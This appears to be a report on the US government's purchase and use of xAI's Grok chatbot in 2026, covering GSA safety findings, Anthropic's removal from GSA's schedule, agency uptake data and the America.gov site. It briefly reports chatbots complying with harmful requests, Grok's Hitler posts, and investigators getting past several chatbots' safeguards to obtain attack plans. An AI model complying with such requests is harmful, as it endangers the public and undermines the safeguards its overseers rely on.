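That same month a government nutrition website was sending visitors to Grok. A White House official defended this to Government Executive (2026) by calling the chatbot "an approved government tool". GSA had approved Grok for sale to agencies, but the website was using the public version. Peters had worried that people would take a GSA listing as a general endorsement, which is roughly what happened here. The White House and the two departments concerned did not explain why they had chosen Grok or what safeguards it had.

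### What GSA's own testers found

On 27 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* revealed that a GSA team studying AI had sent top agency officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team found that the failures went beyond edge cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

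Unsafe compliance means that a model carries out a harmful request. An "unguarded" configuration is presumably one without protective instructions or filters, as in the test without a system prompt that Whitman had planned the previous summer. The finding therefore leaves room for a defence of Grok, since an agency could add its own instructions and perhaps get a well-behaved chatbot. Fast Company reported that GSA had already drafted suggested instructions for government users to give any model, directing it to stay "neutral, factual, and nonpartisan" and to steer people away from controversial topics.

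That defence depends on every agency setting up its guards properly and keeping them in place. By xAI's own account, the wrong instructions were enough to produce the July 2025 posts, and GSA's team described much the same over-compliance that Musk had conceded at the time. xAI may have removed the faulty instructions without changing the underlying tendency to over-comply. Other chatbots had similar weaknesses. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and obtained workable attack plans from all four, though GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

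Several agencies had concerns about Grok, and summaries of the Journal's story tend to confuse which agency raised which. Public Citizen says GSA officials warned that Grok might not fit government ethics standards, but the Journal attributes that doubt to memos by the team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, who had stepped down two weeks earlier. A classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 found particular security concerns with Grok. The Journal also reports a concern that manipulated data could corrupt Grok more easily than other models, which it attributes to people "who have reviewed Grok in the government setting", without naming their agency.

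People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the safety concerns were the main reason Grok was still not on USAi. They also said that GSA officials had recently been told to put xAI's logo on the platform, though the Journal doesn't identify who gave the instruction. The officials added the logo, but USAi still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The testers had no such influence on the schedule. Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA rigorously evaluated frontier models, had followed its procedures in this case and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule". He did not dispute the finding. "Determination" may only mean resolve, but in procurement it also means a formal decision, in which case GSA had reviewed the listing and chosen to keep it. Gruenbaum didn't say what would cause a model to be removed. According to Futurism, the concerns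 had reached Forst, so he apparently knew of them. He had promised Peters that he would fix any gaps in the process.

### How Anthropic lost its place

GSA moved to drop another AI company, Anthropic, at almost the same time. On 27 February the Journal still listed Anthropic's models among those on USAi. By the end of the month President Trump had directed agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", and GSA had announced it was removing the company from both USAi and the schedule.

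Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon. Its rules forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance, and it had refused to let the military use its models in all lawful scenarios. The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI had agreed to language allowing such use. In its announcement, GSA did not mention a failed test or a finding that Anthropic was not a responsible contractor. Forst said that GSA stood with the president "in rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security", and that the work required "alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls".

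A vendor can evidently lose its place on the schedule because of its conduct, but Anthropic lost its place for refusing to accept the government's terms. There are reasons to treat the two cases differently. Any buyer may care whether a supplier will restrict how it uses the product, and an agency head has far less choice about following a presidential directive than about acting on an internal report. Still, the removal affected civilian agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic, and most of them were presumably not asking Claude to develop weapons. GSA kept selling those agencies Grok, which its own team had just described as broadly unsafe without guards.

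Anthropic's exclusion was temporary. In May, Reuters still described the company as blacklisted. But by 27 October, according to Wilkinson, GSA had signed an expanded deal with Anthropic even though the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. GSA's price list, updated on 25 November, includes both Claude and Grok. Claude's discount runs to January 2029, almost two years longer than Grok's.

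### Did agencies use Grok?

Few agencies seem to have ordered Grok. Reuters reviewed agencies' inventories of their AI uses for 2025 in *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, published in May 2026 as xAI's parent company, SpaceX, prepared to sell shares. Of the more than 400 entries that named a vendor, three involved Grok, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Claude.

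The figure of three may be slightly too low. Reuters describes three references to Grok as tests or pilots, at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. It separately reports that the Office of Personnel Management and the health department were using Grok for simple work such as first drafts and social media posts. If those two uses are additional to the three, the total is at least five, still only about 1% of the entries.

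The data have larger gaps. Agencies often left the vendor's name blank, and not all of them defined an AI "use case" the same way. The inventories leave out the Pentagon, which has its own contract with xAI, and usually omit national security work. They cover 2025, when Grok's 42-cent price was available only from late September. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who pointed out some of these inconsistencies to Reuters, still considers the inventory the most comprehensive one outside the military and intelligence agencies.

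Grok's late start explains part of the gap, but Claude and Gemini got their near-zero prices only five or six weeks earlier, and agencies reported about ten times as many uses of each as of Grok. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because agencies could already reach rival models through cloud contracts and could try them on USAi from August. If safety concerns were the main reason Grok was missing from USAi, they may have reduced its use indirectly, because staff who compared models there never came across it.

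Habit probably mattered more. OpenAI's 234 uses include Microsoft Copilot, and a spokesperson for the Office of Personnel Management told Reuters that Copilot was the AI tool its staff used most. The Department of Veterans Affairs let its employees use Copilot and an in-house chatbot called VA GPT, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). An agency with a working chatbot has little reason to add a second one, even at 42 cents, because its security staff would still have to authorise it.

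Several people also told reporters that Grok was not as good as its rivals. A Pentagon source with knowledge of its research agency, DARPA, said that engineers there preferred Claude and Gemini, partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at a Washington think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude peers in performance. Both were talking about defence work, which has different needs from a civilian office. But low use in private business also suggests that Grok was weaker. Netskope, a firm that tracks which AI tools its corporate customers use, told Reuters that 2 in every 1,000 users were using Grok, down from a peak of 5. Companies don't buy through GSA, so federal procurement can't explain their low use of Grok, although some may have avoided it because of its reputation.

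In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a Grok-powered product for Veterans Affairs. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot had not met the department's requirements, which could have concerned safety, security or some function the product lacked. xAI had only recently begun to seek FedRAMP's High authorisation, for sensitive government work, with the Agriculture Department as its sponsor. Three of that department's technology staff did not know of anyone there using Grok.

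None of the federal employees Reuters quotes gives the Hitler posts or the sexualised images as a reason for avoiding Grok. The best direct evidence that safety concerns kept officials away comes from the Pentagon, where the National Security Agency's review deterred some offices, according to the Journal's sources. For civilian agencies, there is better evidence that officials avoided Grok because of habit and quality than because of safety. These causes overlap, since an official who calls another model more reliable may well be thinking of Grok's Hitler posts in July 2025.

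### USAi and America.gov in late 2026

Grok was probably still missing from USAi in November 2026. USAi's public page then described its programming interface as a connection to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without mentioning xAI. The page isn't a full list of models, so Grok can't be ruled out.

A place on the platform had become more valuable by then. GSA began charging agencies for USAi in September 2026, and it promotes the service by offering to save them work. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, said that the agency handles acquisition and testing so that others "can just rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). An agency that accepts this offer also accepts GSA's judgement about which models to leave out.

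Yet GSA also runs a website for the general public that apparently uses Grok. America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026, has a chatbot that answers questions from about 29,000 government websites. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) found that the site names GSA as its operator but does not prominently identify its models. The evidence for Grok is a statement by Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, who told CNBC and the Journal that Grok and Gemini power the site. Gebbia should know which models it uses, because he leads the National Design Studio, the White House team that built it. Google has confirmed its own part in a blog post, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

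The same studio built the nutrition website that sent visitors to Grok in February, so two of Grok's most visible civilian uses came from one White House team. Most of the agencies that could order Grok for 42 cents did not order it.

Using Grok on America.gov does not necessarily contradict GSA's safety study, because the chatbot is tightly restricted. It draws its answers from official pages and links to them. It declines to give investment, tax or legal advice, and on launch day it began refusing political questions too. Neither Stan nor Scribner mentions a check by GSA's safety team before the launch. How the site divides its work between the two models is not public.

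### Do the new rules ask about past conduct?

The government has written two sets of rules for buying language models since the Grok deal, and neither seems to require a vendor to account for its history. OMB issued the first, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025 to carry out the president's order against "woke" AI. Under the memorandum, agencies must obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and a model card, which summarises how the maker built and tested the model. Vendors must also give users a way to report outputs that break the order's principles. Agencies may also request test results, which might reveal old problems, but the memorandum does not require a list of past incidents.

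The second is GSA's own contract clause for AI, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. It mainly protects government data. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA's March 2026 draft had "Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" in its title, and that the June revision narrowed this to safeguarding data within such systems. Grok is sold under an older Carahsoft contract, so the clause may not apply to it yet.

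The final text calls for contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to put accuracy and objectivity first, and to hand over documentation and testing methods on request, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). GSA had cut the order's "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, welcomed the cut because she thought the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also preferred the shorter version but warned that officials could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor.

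The government also reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025 fit that description, but the July posts fit it less well if Musk was right about their cause. A test for unsolicited content would probably also miss the unsafe compliance that GSA's team reported.
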